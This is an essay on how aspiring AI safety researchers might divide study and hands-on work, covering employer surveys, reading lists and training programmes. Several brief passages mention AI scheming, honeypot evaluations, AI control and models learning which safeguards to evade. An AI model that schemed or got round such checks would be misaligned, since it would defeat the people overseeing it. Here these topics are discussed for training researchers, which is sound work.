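People who defend more study reply that researchers can run good experiments on the wrong question. Wentworth's complaint about easy problems is one version of this argument. Interpretability work on sparse autoencoders is a more specific example. Researchers published many papers that refined the method slightly or applied it to one more task. By September 2025 Nanda, who had co-written some of them, thought this kind of paper was no longer worthwhile because the method had not transformed the field as he had once hoped.

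Skilled people spent a lot of time improving autoencoders, which turned out to be less useful than they expected. Perhaps some would have stopped sooner if they had asked what anyone could do with a perfect autoencoder. But a researcher doesn't need a philosophy course to ask that, and people discovered the method's limits largely by using it. Nanda still recommends it for exploring behaviour that nobody understands yet.

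Shah gives a case where argument mattered more. Two or three years before his interview, many people wanted developers to include more alignment research in training data so that models would be better at helping with it. By late 2025 opinion had moved towards filtering it out. Shah mentions two reasons: a model might learn to imitate the malicious AI systems described in the research, and it might learn in detail about the safeguards it would have to evade. He tells the story to explain why companies shouldn't bind themselves to a plan. It also shows the risk for students of learning only how to carry out plans, since a good engineer could have added or removed the documents equally well.

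Researchers don't yet have experiments to test some questions. Thornley's work on shutdown began with such a question. Engineers had nothing to measure until he decided to treat an agent's random choice between options as the sign that it has no preference between them. The philosophy was necessary, and it proved useful when it led to an experiment.

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that their team at Google DeepMind bases much of its work on conceptual arguments about future systems, because they expect a lot of research on current models not to apply to the dangerous ones. One example is the honeypot evaluation, in which researchers give a model what looks like a chance to misbehave unnoticed and see whether the model takes it. Farquhar and Shah doubt that these evaluations matter much for today's models or for superintelligent ones, but think they may matter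 for those in between. They admit that their focus on the future has probably made them late to useful research on present systems.

One of the larger safety teams relies on conceptual reasoning and has missed opportunities as a result. It also expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, so a student who can only make conceptual arguments would not meet its requirements.

A short course in research methods can save months of work. Cullen and colleagues had to rerun their shutdown tests on language models because they had not randomised the order of the options, a precaution that any introductory course on experiments covers. Researchers can also learn such precautions from their own mistakes, but only if they notice them, and Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-wrote in the previous year or two is substantially false.

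A mistake that sets a researcher back three months wastes about 480 hours of full-time work. Learning the basics of Bayesian reasoning and causal inference takes 80 to 120 hours, so it saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one such mistake for every four to six students. That seems quite likely over a career. To do the same, studying eight textbooks would have to prevent 1.7 to 2.5 such mistakes per student, which seems unlikely unless the student uses the mathematics directly in her work.

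### What safety teams say they lack

MATS, the mentoring programme, has twice asked employers what kinds of people they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They describe three types of researcher:

- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one.
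- **Connectors** link experiments to theory, and choose their research on the basis of original ideas about the whole problem.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies, small organisations and funders of independent researchers wanted iterators most. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first. Few wanted connectors, unless the person already had a strong record. According to one of the report's writers, many interviewees asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Small organisations usually form around one founder's ideas and need people to test them. When asked about hiring someone else with big ideas, one interviewee said there were many such people and their ideas weren't very good.

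A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious weakness of the interviews, because an organisation with a research plan will advertise for people to carry it out, even if the plan is wrong, but not for someone to show that it is wrong. The interviews are therefore good evidence about where the jobs are but much weaker evidence about what would most reduce the danger from AI. Another reader, from Anthropic's interpretability team, said that the team's most important vacancy was for managers and that the report underrated research engineers.

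The interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments aren't enough to make someone a connector. Connectors know the literature well, and most can design and run experiments, but they also spend a long time debating with other researchers, who find the flaws in their ideas. A student who hopes to become a connector would get only part of this from reading eight textbooks alone.

A student also doesn't have to finish her reading before she starts research. MATS participants rated seminars and introductory readings higher when they could choose whether to take part. The ratings came from different groups in different years, so other changes may explain the difference, but it fits Nanda's advice to look things up when a project requires it.

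In the last quarter of 2025, MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews, including some with people in governance. Technical teams still strongly preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experimental work. The 2024 interviewees had not agreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, the author said that MATS hadn't formally checked. The forecast about connectors is therefore too uncertain to base a whole degree on. Ryan Kidd of MATS has since said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains would come from finding more amplifiers.

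The teams in the 2025 interviews found research taste the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It means choosing promising directions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. Philosophy and formal epistemology don't appear among the skill gaps. The closest thing is a recommendation that researchers learn some forecasting, some economics of computing power, and the assumptions behind different research programmes. Philosophy might teach taste, since philosophers practise finding hidden assumptions, but none of the studies of philosophy students measured it. Nanda thinks people learn taste mainly through research experience, and much faster with a mentor.

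Employers also rely heavily on recommendations. They have too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they are reluctant to take risks and trust a known colleague's recommendation more than a degree or even a publication. A three-month project with a respected researcher can lead to such a recommendation, unlike the same time spent reading at home.

Many technically strong candidates for governance teams didn't know which government agencies exist or how officials make policy, and the interviewees thought that people learn much of this only by working in government. Someone who wants to advise on AI policy would do better to spend some of the 700 technical hours on a government internship than on more philosophy or programming.

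Shah said his own team also needed people who get things done. A company has to produce one model that follows instructions, runs fast, works in many languages and meets perhaps a hundred other requirements, and a change that makes it safer may make it worse at something else. He told Wiblin that his team already knew what it needed to do, and that the harder part was putting it into practice. Over the previous year or two, its need for software engineers had therefore grown relative to its need for machine-learning researchers. He added that conceptual ability and research taste still mattered, because someone has to design the tests that show whether a change worked.

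### What coding agents change

AI systems now write much of the code that iterators used to write. Some teams told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years and they were moving towards agents that build whole features alone. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools than beginners. They noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix, while beginners often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for purely technical tasks within two to five years.

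Farquhar and Shah now let candidates use coding agents in every engineering interview, and expect most people who choose not to use them to fail. They mostly care how productive someone will be with an agent's help. A student who spends her 700 hours practising without an agent won't develop the skill this team mostly hires for. She should still write some code herself at first, because she has to understand an agent's code well enough to reject it when it is wrong.

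When AI agents speed up coding, researchers spend a larger share of their time on judgement, but this alone doesn't show that they should study how to think. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent writing and running code and four spent choosing the question, designing the experiment and checking the result. If agents make the coding five times as fast, it takes 1.2 weeks and the project takes 5.2. The researcher now spends 77% of her time on judgement instead of 40%, so an improvement in her judgement affects more of her work.

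But with coding agents, a badly chosen project wastes 5.2 weeks of a researcher's time instead of ten. She finds out sooner that it was a bad choice, and can complete almost twice as many projects in a year. If people learn judgement by choosing projects and seeing what happens, coding agents help them learn it faster. Faster coding therefore makes judgement more valuable and also strengthens the case for learning it through experiments rather than books.

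The value of basic statistics rises more clearly. An agent can easily run 20 versions of an experiment overnight. If none has a real effect, but each has a 5% chance of seeming to, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a success. A researcher who reports only that version will mislead her colleagues and probably herself. She needs to know how many versions the agent tried and to test the apparently successful version again on new data.

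Language models also make study faster. Nanda finds that they often outperform novices but rarely experts, and recommends using them to fill gaps in background knowledge. He suggests explaining a technique to a model in one's own words and asking what is missing. He tells students to pretend that somebody else wrote the explanation, so that they get honest criticism rather than flattery. If this works for textbooks too, the estimate of 100 hours per book may be too high, though nobody seems to have measured the time saved.

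How far automation will go is uncertain. Shah points out that even an AI that is superhuman at programming would have new ideas only about programming, which is one part of AI research. He expects AI systems that can do the whole job to arrive later and to be expensive at first. He thinks they will speed up most alignment research about as much as other AI research, because the work is so similar. Governance needs different skills, and he doubts that governments will be as eager to use AI. If he had to change careers, working out how governance can keep up would be one of his top two choices. A student who expects automation soon may therefore have more reason to study how institutions work than epistemology or machine learning.

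### Dividing the first thousand hours

The following split is for someone who knows first-year university mathematics but has little experience of machine learning:

| Work | Programming and research projects | Statistics, Bayesian reasoning and causal inference | Other study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 700 | 200 | 100 on the main arguments about risks from AI |
| Conceptual research | 400 | 100 | 500 on the relevant branch of philosophy, much of it spent writing and debating |
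| Theory of agents | 200 | 100 | 700 on logic, probability, computation and decision theory |

These numbers could easily be wrong by a third in either direction. Even the theorist spends 200 hours on programming and models, because Thornley's proposal shows the value of being able to tell an engineer what to measure. The conceptual researcher spends more time on this work because she has fewer proofs with which to catch her mistakes.

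The order of study and technical work matters, as well as the total time spent. A student of empirical research could begin with the bootcamp, do two or three tiny projects, and only then take the courses in statistics and causal inference. By that point she will have made some of the mistakes the courses describe, and can look for them in her own results.

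## Choosing a reading list for self-study

Between 2012 and 2022, five people around LessWrong and MIRI published reading lists or study plans, and readers argued about all of them. The lists overlap less than one might expect from people worried about the same problem. John Wentworth, who wrote one of them, observes that alignment researchers give wildly different advice and tend to recommend the path they took themselves, so it helps to know what kind of research each author had in mind. Linear algebra, probability and some hands-on machine learning are worth studying for almost anyone. Most of the other subjects on the lists are useful only for certain kinds of theory.

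### Philosophy without Plato (2012)

In December 2012 Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI, published *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant*. Pearl stands for formal methods, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, stands for the science of human reasoning. Muehlhauser complained that introductory courses at the five top American philosophy departments spent much of their time on thinkers who knew nothing of modern logic, probability or science. He proposed twelve substitutions:

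| More | Less |
|---|---|
| Bayesian rationality, biases and how to correct them | Informal "critical thinking skills" |
| Mathematical logic and theory of computation | Term logic |
| Probability theory and Bayesian scientific method | Philosophy of science from before 1980 |
| Psychology of concepts and machine learning | Conceptual analysis |
| Formal and computational epistemology | Epistemology from before 1980 |
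| Physics and cosmology | Metaphysics from before 1980 |
| Psychology of choice | Philosophy of free will |
| Moral psychology, decision theory and game theory | Moral philosophy based on intuitions |
| Cognitive psychology and neuroscience | Philosophy of mind from before 1980 |
| Linguistics and the psychology of language | Philosophy of language from before 1980 |
| Neuroaesthetics (how the brain responds to art) | Aesthetics |
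| Causal models and the psychology of causal perception | Theories of causation from before 1980 |

Term logic is Aristotle's logic of statements like "all men are mortal". Conceptual analysis is the search for a definition that fits people's intuitions about every case.

Muehlhauser also named eight core books for an introductory "mega-course":

- Stanovich, *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*
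- Hinman, *Fundamentals of Mathematical Logic*
- Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*
- Sipser, *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*
- Howson and Urbach, *Scientific Reasoning: The Bayesian Approach*
- Holyoak and Morrison (editors), *The Oxford Handbook of Thinking and Reasoning*
- Dolan and Sharot (editors), *Neuroscience of Preference and Choice*
- Krane, *Modern Physics*

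He warned that these books have many prerequisites. He thought philosophy should be a highly advanced subject, like string theory, that people study after learning a lot of mathematics and science.

When a reader asked Muehlhauser how he hoped to reform philosophy departments without starting a fight, he answered that he couldn't change universities quickly enough to make a difference. He was writing for amateur philosophers, people who teach themselves, and students of computing or mathematics who wanted to work on safe AI. That makes the length of the list a bigger problem, because a self-taught reader usually has no teacher and less time than a student. One reader thought the whole course would need thousands of free hours and might take longer than a medical degree.

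A university philosopher replied that the title roughly described their own graduate training. Their first-year logic course spent less than one lecture on Aristotle, and their teachers had told them that conceptual analysis doesn't work. They guessed that 20–25% of philosophical education at the 25 highest-ranked departments was similar. Muehlhauser said the training was unusual, since one of the Carnegie Mellon philosophers who influenced Pearl had chaired their dissertation committee. He had written that philosophers should train the way students do at Carnegie Mellon, "but even more so". The philosopher agreed only weakly and pointed out that neither of them had data on what departments teach. They also questioned the 1980 cut-off, since much of the best research on biases dates from the 1970s. Muehlhauser replied that he had asked only for less old philosophy.

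Another critic asked for evidence that the training works. The critic challenged Muehlhauser to name a philosophical paper containing a mistake that its author would have avoided by reading Kahneman as an undergraduate, or one outside the philosophy of causation that Pearl's work would have corrected. The request was fair, and the later evidence is mixed. The experiments on statistics courses described earlier offer some support for the row on probability. But the wording of moral puzzles still swayed moral philosophers who claimed expertise on those puzzles, so reading about a bias may do little to remove it.

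The rows on probability, causal models and decision theory are still useful, because alignment researchers use all three. Cosmology and neuroaesthetics have had no obvious use in the field. When the philosopher asked which one or two courses he most wanted, Muehlhauser first described a course that nobody had yet developed, on changing one's mind, based on the Center for Applied Rationality's techniques. He also suggested one that could be taught from existing textbooks, on probability theory and its implications for the philosophy of science. Probability theory is a much better starting point for a self-taught reader than the eight books.

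### Courses for a mathematical problem (2013 and 2014)

Louie Helm first assumed that making AI safe was mostly a programming problem, but later decided it was mostly a mathematical one. His *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* lists 22 subjects, with matching courses at four universities, online courses and textbooks. ("Friendly AI" was MIRI's term for powerful AI that is safe and benefits people.) The subjects run from cognitive science and linear algebra, through set theory, logic and probability, to category theory, which compares structures in different branches of mathematics. Machine learning is seventeenth, and deep learning appears only in a closing line of further topics, alongside game theory, decision theory and formal epistemology. Helm and a colleague had wanted to include formal epistemology in the main list but couldn't find a standard class or textbook they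 would strongly recommend.

Helm pictured an AI that people would write as a program and check before running. He therefore began the programming courses with functional programming, a style in which each part of a program avoids changing anything outside itself, which makes it easier for a computer to check the whole program for errors. Later in the list he added automated verification, the technique for doing this check.

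Helm included advanced logic because he expected the AI to rewrite itself. Suppose an AI accepts a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will never act on a false theorem. If both versions reason from the same axioms, that proof would also show that the axioms don't contradict each other. Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the AI could never approve a successor that reasons as it does. Helm hoped that someone who had studied incompleteness, metamathematics and model theory would find a way around this problem.

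Current models are very different from the program Helm imagined. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can write a full specification of good behaviour to verify them against. Functional programming and verification have therefore become specialist interests. Linear algebra and probability are as useful as he thought, and he correctly expected AI to run on many processors in parallel.

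His readers quickly noticed that the main list contained no game theory, social choice or mechanism design, although an AI that deals with other agents or combines people's preferences will raise questions from all three. UK AISI's grant to Bergemann and Morris suggests their criticism was fair. Another reader objected to MIRI's talk of needing "new fundamental math" while the problem was still so unclear, and Helm's colleague withdrew the word "fundamental".

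In November 2014 MIRI replaced Helm's list with a guide by its researcher Nate Soares, and promised to update it as new lines of research opened. Helm had listed subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, but Soares wanted only what people needed to understand MIRI's work at the time. He also recommended an order for reading MIRI's papers, which pleased a reader who had not known where to start on an earlier attempt.

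Applying this test, Soares dropped functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning. He replaced three books with a single one on computability and logic, and two older books on probability with E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and a textbook on graphical models. He cut down model theory because a reader needed only about two chapters of a textbook he called brutal. He added type theory, a formal language for writing both proofs and programs. A commenter on the guide wrote that the introduction to a new collection of Yudkowsky's essays would recommend some of the dropped books, including one on human reasoning, because they were more relevant there.

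MIRI removed machine learning from its reading list about two years after neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. A programmer who was trying to build a general AI at home complained that MIRI's work was irrelevant to his own, which he thought should worry MIRI. He wanted the list to include at least Russell and Norvig's textbook. Soares replied that in 1950 Claude Shannon described a method that would play perfect chess on an impossibly fast computer. Shannon didn't need to know the tricks of the chess programs of his day, and engineers took almost another half-century to build a machine that beat the world champion. Soares thought that research on safe AI still needed a theoretical step like Shannon's, and that the tricks could come later. He did return the textbook to the list, near the bottom.

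Another reader pointed out that Shannon at least knew that chess is a game for two players who take turns. Theorists who ignore practical AI might get something equally basic wrong about the systems they hope to describe. For instance, they might spend years studying agents that obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms while practical work showed that the axioms were the wrong starting point. Soares put the chance that these axioms would prove inadequate at about 15%. Thornley's later proposal for shutdown drops one of them, although the idea came from philosophy rather than engineering.

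Soares wrote the guide to prepare people to help with MIRI's research, and it is still a sensible route into work like logical induction. But its original purpose has largely gone, because MIRI has since moved most of its effort to public communication and policy. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, has lasted better than the rest of MIRI's old programme. It was the subject of the first paper MIRI released in support of its 2014 agenda, and philosophers and engineers are still working on it.

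### Tools from many fields (2021)

Wentworth's *Study Guide* is for students who want to work on technical problems that nobody yet understands. If the usual tools of a field could solve such a problem, he argues, someone would have solved it already, so a researcher should know a little about the tools of many fields. He thinks the first encounter with a subject teaches the most. For example, someone who has spent a week on control theory knows that a thermostat that reacts too strongly will make a room swing between too hot and too cold. She may recognise the same pattern, and know what to look up, when a company keeps making its model more cautious after complaints about harm and less cautious after complaints about refusals.

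The guide starts with what a good technical university teaches: programming, linear algebra, mechanics, differential equations, probability, microeconomics and proofs. Wentworth adds convex optimisation, which he expects to become a standard course. For alignment, he then recommends causality, information theory, machine learning, algorithms, game theory and statistical mechanics. He also includes biology and economics because cells and markets behave like agents. As a starting point, he suggests asking how to calculate what a bacterium "believes" about its surroundings and what it "wants", given a complete chemical description of it. Students who find this question pointless will probably not enjoy the research the guide prepares them for.

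Some of his advice is useful even to people who reject the rest. He tells readers to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them. He wants students in machine-learning courses to build as much as possible from scratch, since he thinks many introductions only teach people to operate a black box. He also says that some subjects took him a long time to learn. He learned linear algebra from three textbooks, two university courses and two further courses on linear systems, and he strongly recommends only one of these, a set of lectures by the engineer Stephen Boyd.

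The most common complaint was that nobody could cover all this in a reasonable time. Wentworth had said that nobody needs to: "It's a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each subject adds something even if the reader never finishes the list. He took five or six years to learn most of the material, starting in high school. A reader who was about to study full time guessed that someone outside college could do it in half that time, or two and a half to three years. Wentworth found this plausible for some people, though not for most. The first critic advised students to look instead for an experienced mentor who could tell them what they personally needed most.

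Readers also disagreed about what to leave out. Wentworth recommends skipping most courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology, because he thinks they spend too long on tedious detail. One reader said abstract algebra had been very useful for understanding symmetry, and would take it straight after calculus and linear algebra. Another wanted to study at least one subject in depth. This reader had studied formal grammars far beyond the basics and could use a file format's grammar to guess how easily an attacker might exploit the programs that read it, which a quick survey would not have taught them.

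A different objection applies to students who do have the time. Someone who had spent about a year preparing for alignment research argued that Wentworth's approach requires too much background study before students engage with the problem at all. Suppose a researcher wants an AI to be "conservative". Before she can use any mathematics, she has to decide what she means by this and whether it is worth having, and studying dynamical systems or economics won't settle either question. If she starts with the problem, she can narrow down which mathematics she needs. Wentworth would presumably answer that people with few tools don't see how to start. But he concedes part of the point when he recommends keeping a list of hard problems, which a student can do from the first week.

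Wentworth has barely changed his mind since. In *The Plan* (2025) he still hopes to clear up basic confusions about agents and abstraction, use the results to make interpretability reliable, and then look among an AI's internal concepts for a good goal to point it towards. The guide therefore still fits his research, and students who doubt the plan have less reason to follow the guide. One reader returned after four years and realised he had studied roughly what was on the list. He enjoyed having the toolkit and found it useful for modelling the world, but said he didn't yet know whether it would help to improve the world. That is one person's impression, and people who gave up halfway are less likely to come back and comment.

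*A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* (2022) describes using Wentworth's guide more selectively, taking whichever mathematical topics sounded interesting from it and from MIRI's guide. It also reports that a set of articles on the website Arbital was the quickest way to understand why alignment is difficult.

### Two months of epistemology (2022)

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi set himself a course that shared no textbooks with the others. He wanted to help colleagues by studying how people in other fields find things out. In 2022 he felt he was always dealing with urgent problems and never getting better at it, so he decided to spend all his research time for two months on reading. He planned to cover the philosophy of science, engineering, evolutionary biology, sociology and the principles of animation. To avoid reading at random, he wrote down his aims. One was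 to learn how to design experiments on today's models to learn about much more powerful ones. Another was to learn how scientists get more out of evidence they already have, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity partly from the form of known physical laws.

One reader was mildly sceptical of moving from working on problems to thinking about how to think. He quoted a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, that philosophy of science is about as useful to scientists as ornithology is to birds, but said he would wait and see how it went.

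Shimi had published 14 research posts in the previous six months, and hoped to write several a week during the training. The resulting series, *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, has an introduction and six other posts, on subjects such as the analogy behind the birth of thermodynamics and how to use thought experiments. If he wrote those six during the two months, he averaged one every ten days, only slightly faster than before. The number of posts is a crude measure, since one good idea about experiments could be worth more than all of them. Nobody seems to have checked whether the training improved his later research. He did use the approach to teach newcomers in Refine, a programme he ran at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Its participants spent a week on readings, discussions and exercises about epistemology, after which he wrote *Shapes of mind and pluralism in alignment*.

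Shimi has continued to study methods, though not full time. In *A Methodologist's Apology* he argues that a method works by exploiting some regularity in its subject, and fails where that regularity is missing. He thinks this explains why physicists, despite their ability and training, almost always fail at complex problems outside physics. Wentworth has the opposite impression, at least for alignment, and neither offers figures. Shimi also says that alignment has made next to no progress in ten years, which many researchers would dispute. If he is right, that is evidence against every reading list in this section, including his own.

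Shimi has since noticed a drawback of reading with a purpose. In a comment, he wrote that he habitually asked at once whether each new idea would serve his goal, which led him to discard almost every idea and distort the few he kept. A student who adopts Wentworth's list of hard problems could fall into the same habit, so it may help to keep a few hours a week for reading that doesn't have to be useful.

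*A Methodologist's Apology* also contains a story that can serve as a warning about reading lists. In the 18th century the Royal Navy learned to prevent scurvy with lemon juice. Nobody knew about vitamin C, so people later switched to limes, and sailors on polar voyages were still getting scurvy in 1910. The advice to eat citrus was good, but it didn't identify the ingredient that mattered. People who recommend books have a similar problem. Wentworth values Jaynes's book very highly, but he can't easily tell how much of his skill came from the book, from years of practice on problems, or from ability he already had. A student who copies his list may leave out whatever worked. She can reduce the risk by deciding, for each book, what she should be able to do after reading it.

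### A philosophy graduate and a software engineer

Suppose a philosophy graduate has taken one course in logic and no mathematics since school. She wants to do conceptual research on AI systems that accept correction. She could use the lists in this order:

1. From Soares's guide, she takes the paper on corrigibility and reads it before any textbook. She writes down every term and step she can't follow. The result is a better guide to what she lacks than any general list.
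2. From Wentworth's guide, she takes an introductory programming course in Python, and carries on with small programs of her own while she does the rest.
3. From Muehlhauser's eight books, she keeps *Scientific Reasoning*, and reads only the early chapters on probability. They are about the philosophy of science, so she will find the setting familiar.
4. She takes a first course in linear algebra, which Helm and Wentworth both recommend, followed by a machine-learning course in which she builds a small network herself.
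5. She finishes with game theory. Wentworth suggests Eric Rasmusen's *Games and Information*, which deals with players who know different things, as an AI and its overseers do.

Then she goes back to the corrigibility paper. If she can now follow the argument, she should start writing about the problem and showing her work to other people. If she is still stuck on the proofs, she can take a course in proof-writing or find a mathematician to work with. She can skip set theory, category theory, physics and neuroscience. She probably needs Shimi's reading less than an engineer would, because her degree has already taught her to examine arguments.

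The second reader has written software for ten years and wants to study how language models work internally. He can skip all the programming, data structures and algorithms in Helm's and Wentworth's lists. He should begin with machine learning from scratch and learn linear algebra alongside it, looking up each idea when he needs it for his code. After two or three tiny projects, he could take Richard McElreath's course *Statistical Rethinking*, which one of Wentworth's readers recommended because it comes with free lectures and code in several languages. Next he needs a short introduction to causal inference. Pearl's work is the standard source. The main alternative is the Koller and Friedman textbook in Soares's guide, which Wentworth considers unnecessarily long. He should finish with the main arguments about risks from AI, for which the Arbital articles are one option. He doesn't need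 Helm's courses on verification, quantum computing or metamathematics. If he later moves into the theory of agents, he can return to Soares's guide for logic and computability.

Both readers will be tempted to finish every book they start. It is better to stop when they can do something specific:

| Subject | Stop when the reader can |
|---|---|
| Programming | Write a script that puts 100 questions to a model and counts the correct answers, and fix it when it breaks |
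| Linear algebra | Explain what it means to subtract one average activation from another and add the difference to a third |
| Probability | Work out how likely a flagged change is to be sabotage, using new error rates, and say what happens if two monitors make the same mistakes |
| Machine learning | Train a small network without copying the code, and find out why it isn't learning |
| Causal inference | Look at an unfamiliar comparison and say which variables to adjust for and which to leave alone |
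| Game theory | Describe a situation with two players who know different things, and check whether either would gain by acting differently |

Some other signs apply to any subject. If a reader has finished two books in a row and can't name a problem on her list that either has helped with, she should put the third aside and work on one of the problems. The same is true if she keeps choosing a new textbook whenever a project becomes difficult. Before starting a book, it also helps to write down the reason for reading it and then look over the whole list again. *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* describes this method as useful. "I can't follow the second proof in the corrigibility paper" is a much better reason than "Wentworth recommends it", and she can also use it to choose which chapter to read.

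## Choosing a course or fellowship and judging its results

Taught programmes provide deadlines and feedback, which people studying alone usually lack, and many are free. For someone who wants to run experiments, a sensible order is a short introductory course, then a programming bootcamp, then a fellowship with a mentor. They will have to learn statistics and causal inference elsewhere, because none of the programmes below lists a week on either. The figures that programmes publish about their alumni deserve scepticism, because they seldom show how many would have done the same without the programme.

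### What the main programmes teach

The team that ran AGI Safety Fundamentals later founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that now gives the best-known introductory courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material online for two hours with about eight others and an expert. The course covers training methods, interpretability, tests for dangerous behaviour, ways to supervise AI systems on difficult tasks, and AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them). Applicants need only a basic idea of how developers train language models, which a two-hour online course covers. BlueDot Impact also offers 25-hour courses on AI strategy and on governance.

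The outline in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* shows that in early 2023, participants in the older version of the technical course could replace the governance week with one on agent foundations. The organisers later dropped that option. Most beginners will not miss it, but future theorists now have to find material on agent foundations themselves.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London for about 30 people at a time. Its ninth round began on 5 October 2026:

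| Week | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Building and training neural networks |
| 1 | Building a small language model, and interpretability |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards |
| 3 | Designing tests of models and building AI agents |
| 4 | A research project |

Applicants to ARENA must code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and pass a coding test and an interview. The program pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend. People in the Asia-Pacific region who can't leave their jobs can apply to TARA, which teaches the same material on 14 Saturdays.

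The autumn 2026 round of MATS is ten weeks of full-time research and pays $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. MATS then funds some fellows for another six to twelve months. There is no common weekly syllabus, so what a fellow learns depends largely on her mentor. MATS accepts technical researchers who have never done machine learning if they show strong reasoning and research potential, which should interest physicists and philosophers. But competition is severe. According to an unsigned and possibly unofficial analysis of MATS data, the summer 2026 round had about 2,200 applicants for 120 offers.

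Some universities have reading groups too. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week group at MIT that carries no credit and requires no work outside the weekly meetings. Participants start with the basics of machine learning at their own pace. They then cover forecasts of AI progress and how a model can end up with the wrong goals, followed by technical remedies and policy.

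The next table gives rough shares, estimated from these outlines:

| Programme | Machine learning | Theory | Methods of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, technical course | Most of it, but through reading | Very little | No separate unit |
| ARENA | Nearly all, through programming | Some mathematics of reinforcement learning | Part of week 3 |
| MATS | Depends on the mentor | Depends on the mentor | Depends on the mentor |
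| MAIA | An introduction, then reading about techniques | Very little | Forecasting, for about a week |

Some participants in the May and June 2026 round noticed the gap in the last column and told ARENA that they wanted more guidance on what makes a good test of a model, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. A student who arrives already knowing the methods for small samples described earlier would get more out of week 3.

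Of the 1,000 hours suggested earlier for empirical research, BlueDot's course would take up 30 of the 100 hours for arguments about risk, and ARENA about 200 of the 700 technical hours. Someone who can already program could put another 25 hours into BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, in which an expert checks her progress every week, and finish with something to show an employer or a mentor.

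### Advanced readings and readings for strategy

In 2022 Richard Ngo put together Alignment 201, a nine-week sequel to AGI Safety Fundamentals, for people who want to follow current debates among researchers. The first five weeks cover the alignment problem, supervision of difficult tasks, models that learn the wrong lesson from training, interpretability, and "reasoning about reasoning". Readers then spend two weeks on agent foundations, the science of deep learning, or how to get a model to report what it knows. They finish with a literature review or a project proposal.

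The curriculum assumes one course in deep learning and another in reinforcement learning, but Ngo expects that most people who plan to work on alignment should wait until they have significantly more experience than that. He thinks that early in their careers they should generally put their own engineering or research projects first. He also warns readers not to assume that researchers agree on which directions are useful, and encourages them to judge for themselves whether a technique might work on much more capable systems. Someone who has tried to make a technique work on a small model is better able to judge this.

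One reader asked Ngo why alignment courses cover so little of the decades of research on human values. He replied that most people in the field think the hardest part is getting an AI to reliably pursue any chosen goal, and that very capable AI will understand human values anyway. The reader wondered how researchers could check that the AI understands human values if they don't understand those values well themselves. This is a reasonable worry, and a psychologist who shares it could research the question herself instead of waiting for a course to cover it.

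Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, trains people for a different job. Its *AI Futurism Reading List*, which it used with strategy fellows in 2026, has four weeks of core reading, each taking under eight hours. The first week covers when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve, and the others cover takeover by misaligned AI, control, and governance. Readers write no code. In one exercise they enter their own assumptions into a model of AI progress and discuss the resulting forecast. In another they estimate the probability of "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later.

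These exercises make people state a credence and find the assumption it depends on, which is useful practice for conceptual work and governance. The weakness is that nobody will soon learn whether a 20% credence in scheming was too high. A teacher could add questions whose answers will be known within a few months, such as how a particular model will score on a particular test, and track the group's Brier scores. The list also reflects one organisation's opinions, as its compiler says. Decision theory appears only among the optional topics, as a note to add some basics later, so a student of agent theory needs other readings.

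The list takes at most 32 hours, which is a small commitment for anyone going into strategy or governance. An engineer could read only the items Redwood has starred for people with about an hour. This suggestion doesn't conflict with Ngo's advice, which was for future alignment researchers.

### Fellowships for scientists and philosophers

PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence) began running summer fellowships in 2022 for researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. It also supports researchers for longer periods, and one of these was the neuroscientist Adam Shai. In 2024 he, the physicist Paul Riechers and colleagues trained a small model to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal Bayesian observer of this process would assign a probability to each state and update all three after every symbol. The researchers calculated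 these probabilities and found that a linear map could recover them from the model's activations.

To do this, they needed both a theory of prediction from physics and the skill to train and examine a model. Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organisation that continues the work. Their success shows what people from other sciences can do, but not how the average PIBBSS fellow fares. MATS also lists Simplex among the organisations its alumni co-founded. Both programmes may have helped, but anyone who adds up the achievements of several programmes will count some twice.

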